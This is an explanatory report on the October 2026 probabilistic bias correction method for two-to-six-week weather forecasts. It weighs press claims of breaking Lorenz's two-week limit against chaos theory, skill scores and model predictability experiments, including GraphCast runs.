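# The MIT–Microsoft Subseasonal Forecasts and Lorenz's Two-Week Limit on Weather Prediction

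## What was announced in October 2026 and the terms needed to judge it

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method for improving subseasonal forecasts, which cover the weather two to six weeks ahead, usually as weekly averages. Researchers at MIT, Microsoft, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and several other institutions presented it in *Nature* on 14 October 2026. The method compares an existing weather model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, then adjusts the probabilities in the model's new forecasts to correct recurring errors.

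The lead authors are Hannah Guan, an undergraduate at Harvard College, and Soukayna Mouatadid, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Toronto. The project goes back more than a decade, to a collaboration between Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, and Lester Mackey, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft. According to Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, Cohen credits Mackey with the initial idea. The code is open and needs no supercomputer, and Kenya's meteorological office is already trying it on monsoon forecasts.

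In MIT's own account, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, Winn (2026) reports that forecasts for this period "for the first time beat climatologic averages", the long-term averages for the place and time of year. The method also took first place in an international forecasting competition that ECMWF ran in 2025. Winn adds that it doubled the accuracy of "a gold-standard forecasting model".

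The "first time" and doubling claims are both somewhat overstated. *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), a preprint the team posted in April, reports the doubling for ECMWF's AI model. The gains in temperature and pressure were smaller for ECMWF's physics-based model, the usual gold standard. After the centre's routine correction, that model already beat the long-term averages for temperature and pressure, but it had almost no skill for rainfall. The preprint's tests also cover only days 19 to 32 after a forecast is issued, which leaves much of the fifth week and all of the sixth unscored.

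### How Lorenz came into the story

Edward Lorenz, a longtime MIT professor, founded the study of chaos in the atmosphere. In this report, "Lorenz's limit" means the roughly two-week horizon beyond which nobody can predict day-to-day weather, however small the error in the starting measurements.

Some of the coverage presented PBC as a challenge to that idea. The subtitle of *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul 2026), in *Popular Science*, is "And it challenges 50 years of chaos theory in the process." The photo caption makes the milder claim that the model "sidesteps some of the barriers". Fifty years is also too few. Paul and Winn both place Lorenz's work in the 1970s, but the two Lorenz papers cited in the preprint are from 1963 and 1969. A month later, The Boston Globe's *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge* called the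 technique "a tremendous breakthrough", and CBS Boston's *An accurate 6-week weather forecast?* raised the possibility that the researchers had broken through the "predictability desert". Neither phrase mentions Lorenz, but a reader who has heard of a two-week limit will probably make the connection.

Cohen told Winn that Lorenz had proposed a theoretical two-week limit past which "we just can't predict weather", because noise overwhelms the forecast's initial signal. "I never really believed that completely," Cohen said, and he thinks the idea may have kept people from exploring longer ranges. He said the atmosphere can in theory produce endlessly many patterns, but "it likes to fall into these favorite patterns over and over again". He compared them to dominoes, and thinks that once one has fallen, a forecaster can predict the ones that follow.

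The substantive claim here is narrower than the subtitle. If the atmosphere returns to a modest number of preferred patterns, and some of them tend to follow others, then knowing today's pattern shifts the odds for the week that begins 19 days from now. For example, a cold week might become more likely than the calendar alone would suggest. That doesn't mean anyone can tell which day of that week will bring snow. Cohen could be right that some patterns tend to follow others without contradicting Lorenz's limit, because "predicting the weather" can mean predicting either the state of the atmosphere on a given day or the odds for a week's average.

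Guan and colleagues accept the two-week limit in their preprint, on which Cohen is a corresponding author. Citing Lorenz, they describe it as "a transition in predictability" beyond which small differences in the starting conditions can lead to dramatically different outcomes, and a single forecast cannot capture that uncertainty. They therefore do what forecasters at this range generally do and predict a distribution, a set of probabilities over what might happen. Lapointe gave the same account, without challenging chaos theory.

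Cohen also gave Lapointe a different explanation of the gains from the one he gave Winn. He said that weather models make systemic errors, and that merely correcting them can make an unskilful model skilful. This explanation does not depend on the dominoes. Both explanations could be true, since a model might already simulate the dominoes but have systemic errors in its output. Each still needs its own evidence.

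### The predictability desert

Forecasters call the subseasonal range the "predictability desert" because forecasts there have had so little skill. The preprint cites a November 2012 article by Vitart, Robertson and Anderson in the World Meteorological Organization's *Bulletin* (WMO, 2012) for the phrase, but the phrase is older. The *Subseasonal to Seasonal Prediction Research Implementation Plan* (WWRP, 2012), published that June by the two international research programmes behind a new subseasonal project, already says people had "long" considered the range a desert.

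The planners explained the name by pointing to the limited help that subseasonal forecasts get from the sources of skill used at shorter and longer ranges. Daily forecasts depend on knowing the present state of the atmosphere, and much of that information is lost after two weeks. Seasonal forecasts depend on slow changes in the ocean, which have little influence within a few weeks. The subseasonal range had also received far less attention than daily and seasonal forecasting, so the name partly reflected neglect. Andrew Robertson, a co-chair of the project that grew out of the plan, said in State of the Planet's *Q&A* (2019) that until recently nobody could predict subseasonal variations successfully, and that better models were starting to change this.

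More recent accounts emphasize the limits of the models. Guan and colleagues write that small errors at each time step compound into large ones over several weeks, and that the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice are hard to simulate together because they interact while changing at different speeds. Jadwiga Richter and Everette Joseph of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, writing in Eos in October 2025, add that forecasts three to four weeks ahead are sometimes strikingly accurate, but nobody can yet reliably predict when these periods, which forecasters call windows of opportunity, will occur.

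The predictability desert and Lorenz's limit begin at about the same lead time, but they are different things. Lorenz's limit is a property of the atmosphere, and no improvement in models or instruments would remove it. The desert is the range where forecasts have performed poorly, and better models, measurements or statistics can shrink it. The two overlap, since chaos causes the fading influence of the starting conditions that the 2012 planners described. But a team can improve forecasts in the desert without changing the limit. This team set out to do that, and a workshop version of its paper was titled *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*.

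### What the forecasts predict

The average temperature in Boston over the week beginning 15 January can illustrate most of the technical terms needed to judge the claims.

*Climatology* is the long-term record of weather for a place and time of year. Guan and colleagues build it for this week using the rules of the ECMWF competition. They take the weeks beginning on 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 January in each of the past 20 years, which gives 100 values, and find the four temperatures that divide those values into five equal groups, called *quintiles*. Someone who knows only the date should give each quintile a probability of 20 percent, and this is the baseline forecast that any other has to beat.

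An *ensemble* is a set of many runs of the same model, each from a slightly different starting point or with slightly different internal settings. ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble had 51 runs until June 2023 and has had 101 since. The forecast probability of an outcome is the share of runs that produce it, so if 28 percent of them put the Boston week in the warmest quintile, the forecast for that quintile is 28 percent.

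A *hindcast* is a forecast of a past date made with today's model. Alongside each new forecast, ECMWF runs a smaller, 11-member ensemble for the corresponding date in each of the previous 20 years. Weather services don't need hindcasts for forecasts a few days ahead, because model error is seldom dominant at that range. At subseasonal range, as WWRP's planners noted, this error is too large to ignore, and measuring it takes many past cases.

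Hindcasts reveal a model's *systematic error*, or bias, which is the part of its error that repeats from year to year. If hindcasts for mid-January in Boston average two degrees too warm over 20 years, this year's forecast will probably be too warm as well, and a forecaster can adjust for it. The error that comes from chaos pushes the forecast in different directions in different years, so a method that learns from past errors can correct only the systematic part.

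ECMWF already makes a correction of this kind. The *raw* forecast counts how many model runs fall into each quintile of the observed climate, so a model with a warm bias puts too many runs in the top quintile. The *debiased* forecast uses quintiles from the model's own hindcasts, which have the same bias, so most of it cancels. Much of the argument over how far PBC advanced the field depends on whether it is compared with the raw or the debiased forecast.

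### How the score works

The preprint's main measure is the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). For one place and one week, the first step is the ranked probability score (RPS):

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

Here $F_k$ is the forecast probability that the week's value falls below the upper edge of quintile $k$. $O_k$ is 1 if the value fell below that edge and 0 otherwise. A lower RPS is better. Because the sum runs over cumulative probabilities, if the warmest quintile occurs, a forecast that favoured the second-warmest gets a lower RPS than one that favoured the coldest.

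The second step compares the forecast with climatology over every cell $g$ of a global grid:

$$\mathrm{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{RPS}_g}{\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{RPS}^{\mathrm{clim}}_g}$$

$\mathrm{RPS}^{\mathrm{clim}}$ is the score of a forecast that gives each quintile a 20 percent probability. The weight $w_g$ is the cosine of the latitude, because grid cells shrink towards the poles. The preprint applies this to temperature and rainfall over land and to sea-level pressure everywhere, for week 3 (days 19–25) and week 4 (days 26–32).

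A perfect forecast has an RPSS of 1, and a forecast only as good as climatology has an RPSS of 0. An RPSS of 0.05 means the forecast's squared error is 5 percent smaller than climatology's, and −0.05 means it is 5 percent larger.

A score of 0.05 reflects only a little knowledge. Suppose the true odds for the Boston week, from coldest quintile to warmest, are 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 percent, and a forecaster states exactly those odds. Over many such weeks, the forecaster would score about 0.05. The forecaster knows that a very warm week is somewhat likelier than usual and a very cold one somewhat less likely, but the very cold week will still occur about one time in eight. Describing a doubled skill score as "doubled accuracy" is misleading, because going from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the squared error only from 95 percent of climatology's to 90 percent.

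Negative scores are also easy to misread, because a model can have a useful signal and still score worse than climatology. With the same true odds, a second forecaster who leans the right way but too far might give 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Those forecasts contain the same information about which way the week will lean, but they score about −0.07 on average, worse than a forecast based only on the date. Reducing the overconfidence, or removing a constant warm shift, will lift such a model's score above zero without adding any new knowledge of the atmosphere.

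Breaking Lorenz's limit would require skill at predicting the day-to-day state of the weather more than two weeks ahead. The preprint's forecasts give weekly odds, which are a less demanding target, so a positive score in week 3 or week 4 does not by itself break the limit. Two questions remain, which are whether the forecasts passed the limit and where their skill came from. Answering the second requires identifying which slow or recurring patterns in the atmosphere and ocean make some weeks depart predictably from the averages, and whether PBC uses them.

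## Theory: what Lorenz's limit says and what it leaves open

Lorenz reached the limit in two steps. In 1963 he showed that forecasts of a system that never repeats itself must eventually fail unless the forecaster knows its present state exactly. In 1969 he argued that in a fluid like the atmosphere, better measurements can postpone the failure only so far. The 1970s date that the press gives for the limit may come from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that the talk was an informal account of the 1969 results.

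### 1963: a limit without a number

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a very simple model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. It has three equations, in which a dot means a rate of change:

$$\dot X = -\sigma X + \sigma Y, \qquad \dot Y = -XZ + rX - Y, \qquad \dot Z = XY - bZ$$

$X$ is proportional to the strength of the overturning and $Y$ to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. $Z$ measures how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. Lorenz set $\sigma = 10$, $r = 28$ and $b = 8/3$ and ran 6,000 steps on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer, which took about a second per step. Nothing in the equations is random, so the present values of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ fix the entire future. But after about 1,650 steps the fluid began to reverse its direction at irregular intervals, and it never settled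 into a cycle.

Lorenz's general argument applies to any system whose variables stay within bounds, not just to these equations. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences between states always stayed small, what followed the second visit would stay close to what followed the first, and the system would nearly repeat itself forever. So in a system that doesn't keep nearly repeating itself, small differences must grow. The atmosphere appears to be such a system, apart from regular cycles such as day and night and the seasons. Lorenz concluded that predicting its sufficiently distant future is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly".

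Lorenz did not know how distant "sufficiently distant" was. For the real atmosphere, he wrote, it could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries". Lorenz (1982) made the same point two decades later. The atmosphere's lack of repetition is enough to establish that it is unstable, but not how soon the uncertainty must become large.

The 1963 paper also describes a sequence that resembles Cohen's dominoes. The model fluid circles around one of two steady states, which correspond to overturning in opposite directions, and occasionally crosses to the other. Lorenz noticed that each peak in $Z$ almost exactly determines the next, and that the fluid changes direction after any peak higher than about 38.5. Someone who had never seen the equations could therefore make forecasts from a chart of past peaks. A chaotic system can have patterns it often returns to, and an observer can learn which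 tends to follow which. But the chart can forecast only a limited number of peaks ahead, because an error in measuring the latest peak grows each time the forecaster applies it.

### How long a smaller error helps

In an idealized version of that chart, Lorenz had the error exactly double at every step. Suppose forecast errors in the atmosphere did the same, doubling every $\tau_d$ days until they reached saturation, the point at which the forecast is no closer to the truth than a weather map picked at random. If the error starts at $E_0$ and saturates at $E_{\mathrm{sat}}$, the forecast lasts for

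$$T = \tau_d \log_2\!\left(\frac{E_{\mathrm{sat}}}{E_0}\right)$$

An error that starts at 1 percent of its saturation level takes about 6.6 doublings to saturate, or about 13 days if it doubles every two days. This is only a rough guide, because real errors grow more slowly as they approach saturation. Halving the initial error adds two days, and cutting it to a hundredth of its size adds about 13.

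If errors double at a fixed rate, each extra day of forecast requires more accurate measurements than the last, but there is no limit to how far ahead a forecast can reach. A two-week horizon would then reflect the quality of the measurements, and a weather service with enough money could always extend it by improving them. Palmer stresses that this is true of the 1963 model, where a small enough initial error allows a forecast arbitrarily far ahead. The model most people associate with chaos therefore can't be the source of Lorenz's limit as this report defines it.

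### 1969: why the limit might be absolute

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that two nearly identical states of certain fluids come to differ as much as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time. He suggested that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. A forecast of an individual cloud soon no longer resembles the real cloud. By then the error has begun to affect the forecast winds and temperatures of the larger system around the cloud, and it then spreads to larger systems still. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller scales, but errors grow faster at those scales, so each improvement extends the forecast by less time than the one before.

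To estimate how long motions of different sizes stay predictable, Lorenz divided them into 21 scales, each half the size of the last, from 40,000 km down to 38 metres. He calculated how long the average error would take to saturate at each scale. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. *Revisiting Lorenz’s and Lilly’s Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) gives the exact figure for the largest scale as 16.8 days.

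In the early 1970s the meteorologist Douglas Lilly gave a simpler version of the argument that needs only the turnover time, which is roughly how long an eddy takes to turn over once. In three-dimensional turbulence this time falls as the size of the eddy to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 of the time. Assume that once errors have spoiled one scale, they take about one turnover time to spoil the next scale up. Even if they start at an infinitely small scale, they will then reach the largest eddies, whose turnover time is $\tau_0$, after

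$$T = \tau_0\left(1 + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-4/3} + \dots\right) = \frac{\tau_0}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,\tau_0$$

If the largest eddies took five days to turn over, for example, the limit would be 13.5 days. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of only the ten largest scales, down to eddies 1/512 the size of the largest, would come within about three hours of that limit.

Palmer illustrates the same idea with rounder numbers. He starts with a model that gives good forecasts for seven days and supposes that each halving of its grid spacing adds half as much time as the previous one, for a total of 14 days. With the factor of 0.63, the total would be 19 days. The argument gives good reason to expect some finite limit, but it can't show that the limit is two weeks, because the total depends on the starting forecast length and the factor chosen.

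Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, later put the argument in terms of ordinary forecast errors. Errors at the smallest scales saturate within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at the larger scales, even if the forecaster knew those scales perfectly at the start. These errors then double every three days, so the temperature error would reach eight degrees after nine more days if the growth never slowed. He concluded that there seemed to be "an absolute limit of a few weeks" on forecasting day-to-day weather.

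### When the limit disappears

The series has a finite sum only because small eddies turn over so much faster than large ones. Whether they do depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how the energy of the wind is divided among scales. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and suppose the energy falls off as $k^{-p}$. The turnover time is then

$$\tau(k) \propto k^{-3/2}E(k)^{-1/2} \propto k^{-(3-p)/2}$$

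With $p = 5/3$, the value for three-dimensional turbulence, the exponent is the 2/3 used above. With $p = 3$ the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. Each halving of scale adds the same amount of time, and the sum grows without bound. The slides for ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) give the general rule that the limit is finite only if $p$ is less than 3. A steeper spectrum leaves so little energy in the small eddies that they are slow to disturb the larger ones, and better measurements can again extend the forecast range. Lorenz himself attached this condition to his 1969 result.

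The slope of the atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to −3 at the scale of ordinary weather systems and close to −5/3 at smaller scales. Lorenz, however, emphasized results that used −5/3 for the weather systems too. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, describe this as part of the main objection to his model, since a −3 spectrum fits both theory and observations better at the scale of weather systems. In their generalized version, predictability is unlimited with a −3 spectrum and limited with a −5/3 spectrum.

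The objection probably changes the estimated length of the limit more than the principle that a limit exists. Where the spectrum is steep, each halving of scale adds about the same amount of time, so the total comes to more than 2.7 turnover times. But the spectrum becomes shallower after only a few halvings, and the sum then converges.

Friction between air molecules smooths out the smallest motions. Pielke, Shen and Zeng, replying to Palmer in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, conclude that a butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because friction dominates at its scale. They may well be right, but the limit hardly depends on butterflies. In the five-day example, all the eddies smaller than a millionth of the largest add only about two minutes to the total. For a weather system thousands of kilometres across, a millionth is a few metres, and nobody measures all the eddies of that size.

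Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) make a similarly qualified claim in *The real butterfly effect*. They find evidence for the effect when the initial errors are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the scales at which friction takes over. When Palmer wrote in 2024, mathematicians had still not settled whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have a finite prediction limit, however small the initial error.

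Small eddies may also not be the main reason forecasts fail today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that forecasts of features roughly 10 to 1,000 km across may often fail because of these large-scale errors, not only because of errors that spread up from the smallest scales. If so, better measurements and models can still improve such forecasts considerably before they reach Lorenz's limit.

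### Where "two weeks" came from

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 paper and came from Jule Charney's committee. In the early 1960s, the planners of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international effort to observe and model the atmosphere, needed to show funders that longer forecasts were feasible. The committee turned to the few global models that existed, which disagreed badly. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2023) recount in *Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* that errors did not grow at all in one model, doubled every ten days in another and doubled every five days in Yale Mintz's model.

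The committee adopted the five-day doubling time for errors, and in 1966 it put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". At that rate, an error of one degree grows to about 2.6 degrees after one week and 7 degrees after two, which is why two weeks looked like the borderline. After a month the error would be 64 degrees, and the forecast would be worthless.

The two-week limit was a judgement about when forecasts stop being useful, and some information lasted longer. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, quote results from the 1966 experiments in which the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability only after 19 to 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error. Estimates of the error doubling time fell from five days to around three by about 1970, and fell further in the early 1980s, but the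 two-week figure remained.

Bo-Wen Shen, a mathematician at San Diego State University, has argued in this series of papers that the work of the 1960s never established the two-week limit as a property of the atmosphere. He and his colleagues point out that the 1969 model is linear and leaves out friction, radiation and the temperature contrasts that power storms. In 1984, Lorenz himself found that motions between 625 and 1,250 km across became unpredictable in his model within a day and a half, far sooner than in ECMWF's forecast model. When he changed the energy spectrum, they remained at least slightly predictable for five days. In related work, a similar change raised the limit for very long waves from 16.3 to 20.6 days.

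Shen, Pielke and Zeng question whether the series must have a finite sum. If the scales are evenly spaced in wavenumber, with each step adding the same amount instead of doubling, the series becomes $1 + 2^{-2/3} + 3^{-2/3} + \dots$, which has an infinite sum. An anonymous referee in the open review of *Revisiting Lorenz’s and Lilly’s Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* called the reasoning wrong, arguing that the physics of turbulence determines the spacing, so it can't be chosen freely.

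The referee's argument is stronger. With even spacing, an error would need a full turnover time to pass from wavenumber 1,001 to wavenumber 1,000, although eddies at those wavenumbers are practically the same size. Each doubling step represents a physical process, in which an eddy disturbs a noticeably larger one.

Shen's group has a good case against the two-week figure but a weaker one against the existence of a finite limit. Shen's summary of *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* calls two weeks "a hypothesis rather than a universal ceiling", which seems fair given what was known in the 1960s. Lorenz later questioned some of the assumptions in calculations like his 1969 one, though he noted that their results agreed reasonably well with those of more conventional methods. Modern model experiments also give estimates of around two to three weeks for the limit.

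In a 2007 interview, Lorenz said that the upper limit might be around two weeks, and that useful day-to-day forecasts might reach it in another 20 years or so. The two-week figure is an average. Palmer notes that predictability varies with the initial state of the atmosphere, so the horizon is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

### What the limit leaves open

Lorenz always left open the possibility that some aspects of the atmosphere could be predicted more than a few weeks ahead. In 1975 he accepted that nobody could forecast the day-to-day sequence of weather a season ahead, but asked whether someone could still predict that the next winter would be colder than normal. He wrote that the answer depends on "how slowly large errors will approach their limiting amplitude" rather than on how quickly small errors grow.

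His main example was sea surface temperature, which affects the weather but usually changes more slowly. If the average weather differs between patterns of sea temperature, a forecaster who knows which pattern is present can use the average for that pattern instead of the long-term average for all years. This should give some skill for as long as the sea temperatures are predictable, particularly if the forecast is for an average over time. Over moderate periods, it may be enough to assume that the sea temperatures will stay the same.

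Lorenz also described a second possibility, which he called almost-intransitivity. A system may stay in one type of behaviour for a long time and then switch to another, even though no part of it obviously has to change slowly. He had ice ages in mind, and he saw something similar in laboratory experiments with rotating dishes of fluid. Cohen's favourite patterns are a related idea on a scale of weeks. In both cases, knowing the present regime helps predict the statistics of what comes next.

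The same paper distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction. A prediction of the first kind concerns how the statistics of the weather will actually change over time. A prediction of the second kind concerns how they would respond to some condition, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, whether or not that condition occurs. People often misremember this distinction, and many scientists use "first kind" for forecasts from the initial state of the atmosphere and "second kind" for forecasts from boundary conditions, such as the temperature of the sea beneath it.

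Sea temperature can therefore appear in either. Using today's sea temperatures to forecast next month's odds is a prediction of the first kind. Fixing the sea temperatures in a model to see what weather goes with them is a prediction of the second kind. PBC gives odds for particular weeks on the calendar, so its forecasts resemble the first kind, even if part of their skill comes from what others would call boundary conditions. (Lorenz preferred to keep the word "climatic" for changes that take longer than a year or two, but he said that the same procedures apply to shorter ones.)

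Averages also become unpredictable eventually, because averaging a series that never repeats doesn't make it repeat. But Lorenz saw no reason why they should all become unpredictable equally soon. He suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. By the same reasoning, a week's average can remain slightly predictable after the sequence of daily weather within it has become unpredictable.

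The Boston week from the previous section shows how small such a signal might be. Suppose the weekly average temperature follows a bell curve, and that some slow condition has two equally common phases. One phase makes the week warmer by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the other makes it colder by the same amount. The total variance over all years stays as it was. The slow condition then accounts for $0.3^2$, or 9 percent, of that variance, and the other 91 percent comes from weather that nobody can predict at this range. The warmest quintile begins 0.84 standard deviations above the long-term average, so in the warm phase its probability is

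$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84 - 0.3}{\sqrt{0.91}}\right) \approx 0.28$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a very warm week rises from 20 percent to about 28 percent, and the chance of a very cold one falls to about 12 percent. These are almost exactly the odds that earned an RPSS of about 0.05 in the earlier example.

The growth of small errors does not erase such a signal. Two forecasts that start from slightly different states of the atmosphere, both in the warm phase, will differ on every storm within a few weeks. But because they share the warm phase, their January weeks in Boston will still be slightly more alike, on average, than two picked at random from the record. The difference between them levels off at 91 percent of the usual variance and stays there until the slow condition changes. The 1969 model had no ocean or other slow component, so it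 could not show this remaining similarity.

The same signal is weaker for a single day, because daily temperatures vary more than weekly averages. If the standard deviation were four degrees for weekly averages and six for individual days, the shift of 1.2 degrees would be only 0.2 daily standard deviations. The chance that a given day falls in the warmest fifth for the date would rise to about 26 percent. The forecaster would have to give the same 26 percent for all seven days, with no way to tell which would be warm.

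## Model experiments: how far ahead the weather could be predicted

Meteorologists use twin experiments to see how soon two nearly identical states of the atmosphere diverge in a weather model, since they can't run the real atmosphere twice. They run the model once and treat the result as the true weather. Then they run it again from a very slightly different starting state, which amounts to forecasting that weather with a perfect model and almost perfect measurements. The forecast is useless once the difference between the two runs reaches saturation.

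Researchers often track the difference through the winds. If $u$ is the eastward wind and $v$ the northward wind, the difference kinetic energy is

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

where the variance is across the runs at the same place and time. It starts near zero, grows, and levels off at saturation.

A twin experiment measures the predictability of the model. Both runs share the model's faults, so comparing them can't reveal those faults. If small errors grow more slowly in the model than in the atmosphere, the experiment will overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Its result applies to real weather only to the extent that errors grow realistically in the model, and the newest experiments have led to a dispute over whether they do in AI models.

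### How much better forecasts could get

The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), who distinguish two limits in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with today's models and measurements. The intrinsic limit, which is the kind Lorenz's limit refers to, is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect.

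Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for midlatitude weather at about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. They used a common criterion that compares forecast and observed departures from normal in the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up. A forecast counts as useful while the correlation between the two stays above 0.6.

To estimate the intrinsic limit, the team ran ECMWF's global model, with a grid spacing of about 9 km, for 20 days from each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. For each date they made two ensembles of ten runs. The starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere that day in one ensemble, and by a tenth as much in the other.

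With realistic starting errors, the runs reached saturation after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth the size, they took 14 to 15 days. The results were similar in winter and summer and in both hemispheres. The team concluded that a tenfold reduction in starting error would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Reducing the error by 20 percent would add about one day, and halving it would add about two.

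In one case that illustrates the loss of predictability, a cold surge in early January 2016 brought temperatures more than 5°C below normal to most of northern Europe. The 15-day forecast from 24 December missed it. A second run, whose starting state differed by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States.

The limit was much shorter for small features. It was under three days for those smaller than 200 km, under five days for those smaller than 400 km and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

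A simple equation fitted the growth of the errors well:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of its saturation level. The rate $\alpha$ describes how fast existing errors grow in large weather systems. The rate $\beta$ describes how fast thunderstorms and other small-scale processes feed new error into those systems, however good the starting state was. Solving the equation for a forecast that starts with no error at all gives the time it takes to reach some tolerable error $\varepsilon_*$:

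$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1 + (\alpha/\beta)\,\varepsilon_*}{1-\varepsilon_*}\right)$$

If $\beta$ is zero, $T$ is infinite and better measurements can always extend the forecast, but any $\beta$ above zero makes $T$ finite. With a starting error of one ten-billionth, the team's fitted equation gave almost the same curve as with a tenth of today's error.

That last step relied on the fitted curve, because the team did not run the model with starting errors smaller than a tenth of their present size. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested smaller errors in ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they reduced the starting error in steps to a thousandth of its present size. Down to about a tenth, each cut by a given factor extended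 the forecast range by about the same amount. Further cuts extended it less, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Selz and Craig measured the range as the time the error took to reach a quarter of its saturation level, so their figure is not really shorter than the 14 to 15 days. They used a single starting date, but the levelling off is direct evidence for a finite limit in this kind of model.

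Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of ten-day forecasts on an American model with a 3 km grid, and the errors grew at a similar pace. Because the two models are quite different, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them, though they could still share a fault.

In a published comment, Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the team's methods, including its treatment of model error. Sun and colleagues replied in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) that model error does not affect the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. This is correct as a definition, but estimating the limit still requires an actual model, and a different model could give a different estimate. The original paper acknowledged this and added that better models would probably show faster error growth at small scales, which would mean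 its estimate was too optimistic. Zhang was less cautious in Penn State's *Predictability limit*, saying the team believed it had found the limit, which averaged about two weeks.

### A longer limit in the tropics

In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018), Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran a twin experiment on a global 4 km grid. A grid this fine lets a model simulate large thunderstorms directly instead of estimating their average effect, so Judt could follow errors from single storms up to the scale of the planet. The errors behaved much as Lorenz had proposed in 1969, limiting how far ahead the weather could be predicted however small they were at the start. Judt put the average limit for the lower atmosphere at two to three weeks.

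The average combines regions with very different limits. A 2020 analysis of the same runs, *Atmospheric Predictability of the Tropics, Middle Latitudes, and Polar Regions*, gave a little over two weeks for the middle latitudes and the poles, but more than 20 days for the tropics. The tropical figure is a lower bound because the tropical errors never reached saturation during the run, as Judt had already noted in slides from 2017, *MPAS Predictability Experiment*.

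If the real tropics behave like Judt's model, some large-scale features there may still be predictable from day to day when week 3 of a subseasonal forecast begins. But the tropical estimate is less certain than the midlatitude one. Zhang and colleagues warned that even models with grids this fine might not fully reproduce tropical waves and the storms that travel with them.

All these limits apply to a single forecast of the weather at a given moment. An ensemble can stay useful for longer, because averaging many runs removes much of the unpredictable detail. Buizza and Leutbecher estimated in 2015 that ECMWF's ensemble kept some skill for up to about 23 days.

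### GraphCast and the 30-day forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week figure most directly. It uses GraphCast, an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

GraphCast is a neural network, so a computer can work out how a small change to any number in the starting state would alter the forecast's error many days later. Vonich and Hakim took the ERA5 state for a date in 2020, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with ERA5 for those two days. They changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times. They then repeated the whole process, lengthening the forecast by three days each time, until it covered 14 days, or 32 days for a smaller set of dates.

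This treatment reduced the average error on day 10 by 86 percent, with a reduction of at least 77 percent for each of the 732 starting times. In the 61 cases fitted over 32 days, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the fitting adds information about the weather throughout January to the starting state for 1 January, and a forecaster on that day would not have it. Vonich and Hakim claim that such starting states exist, but say they don't know whether anyone could find them in real time.

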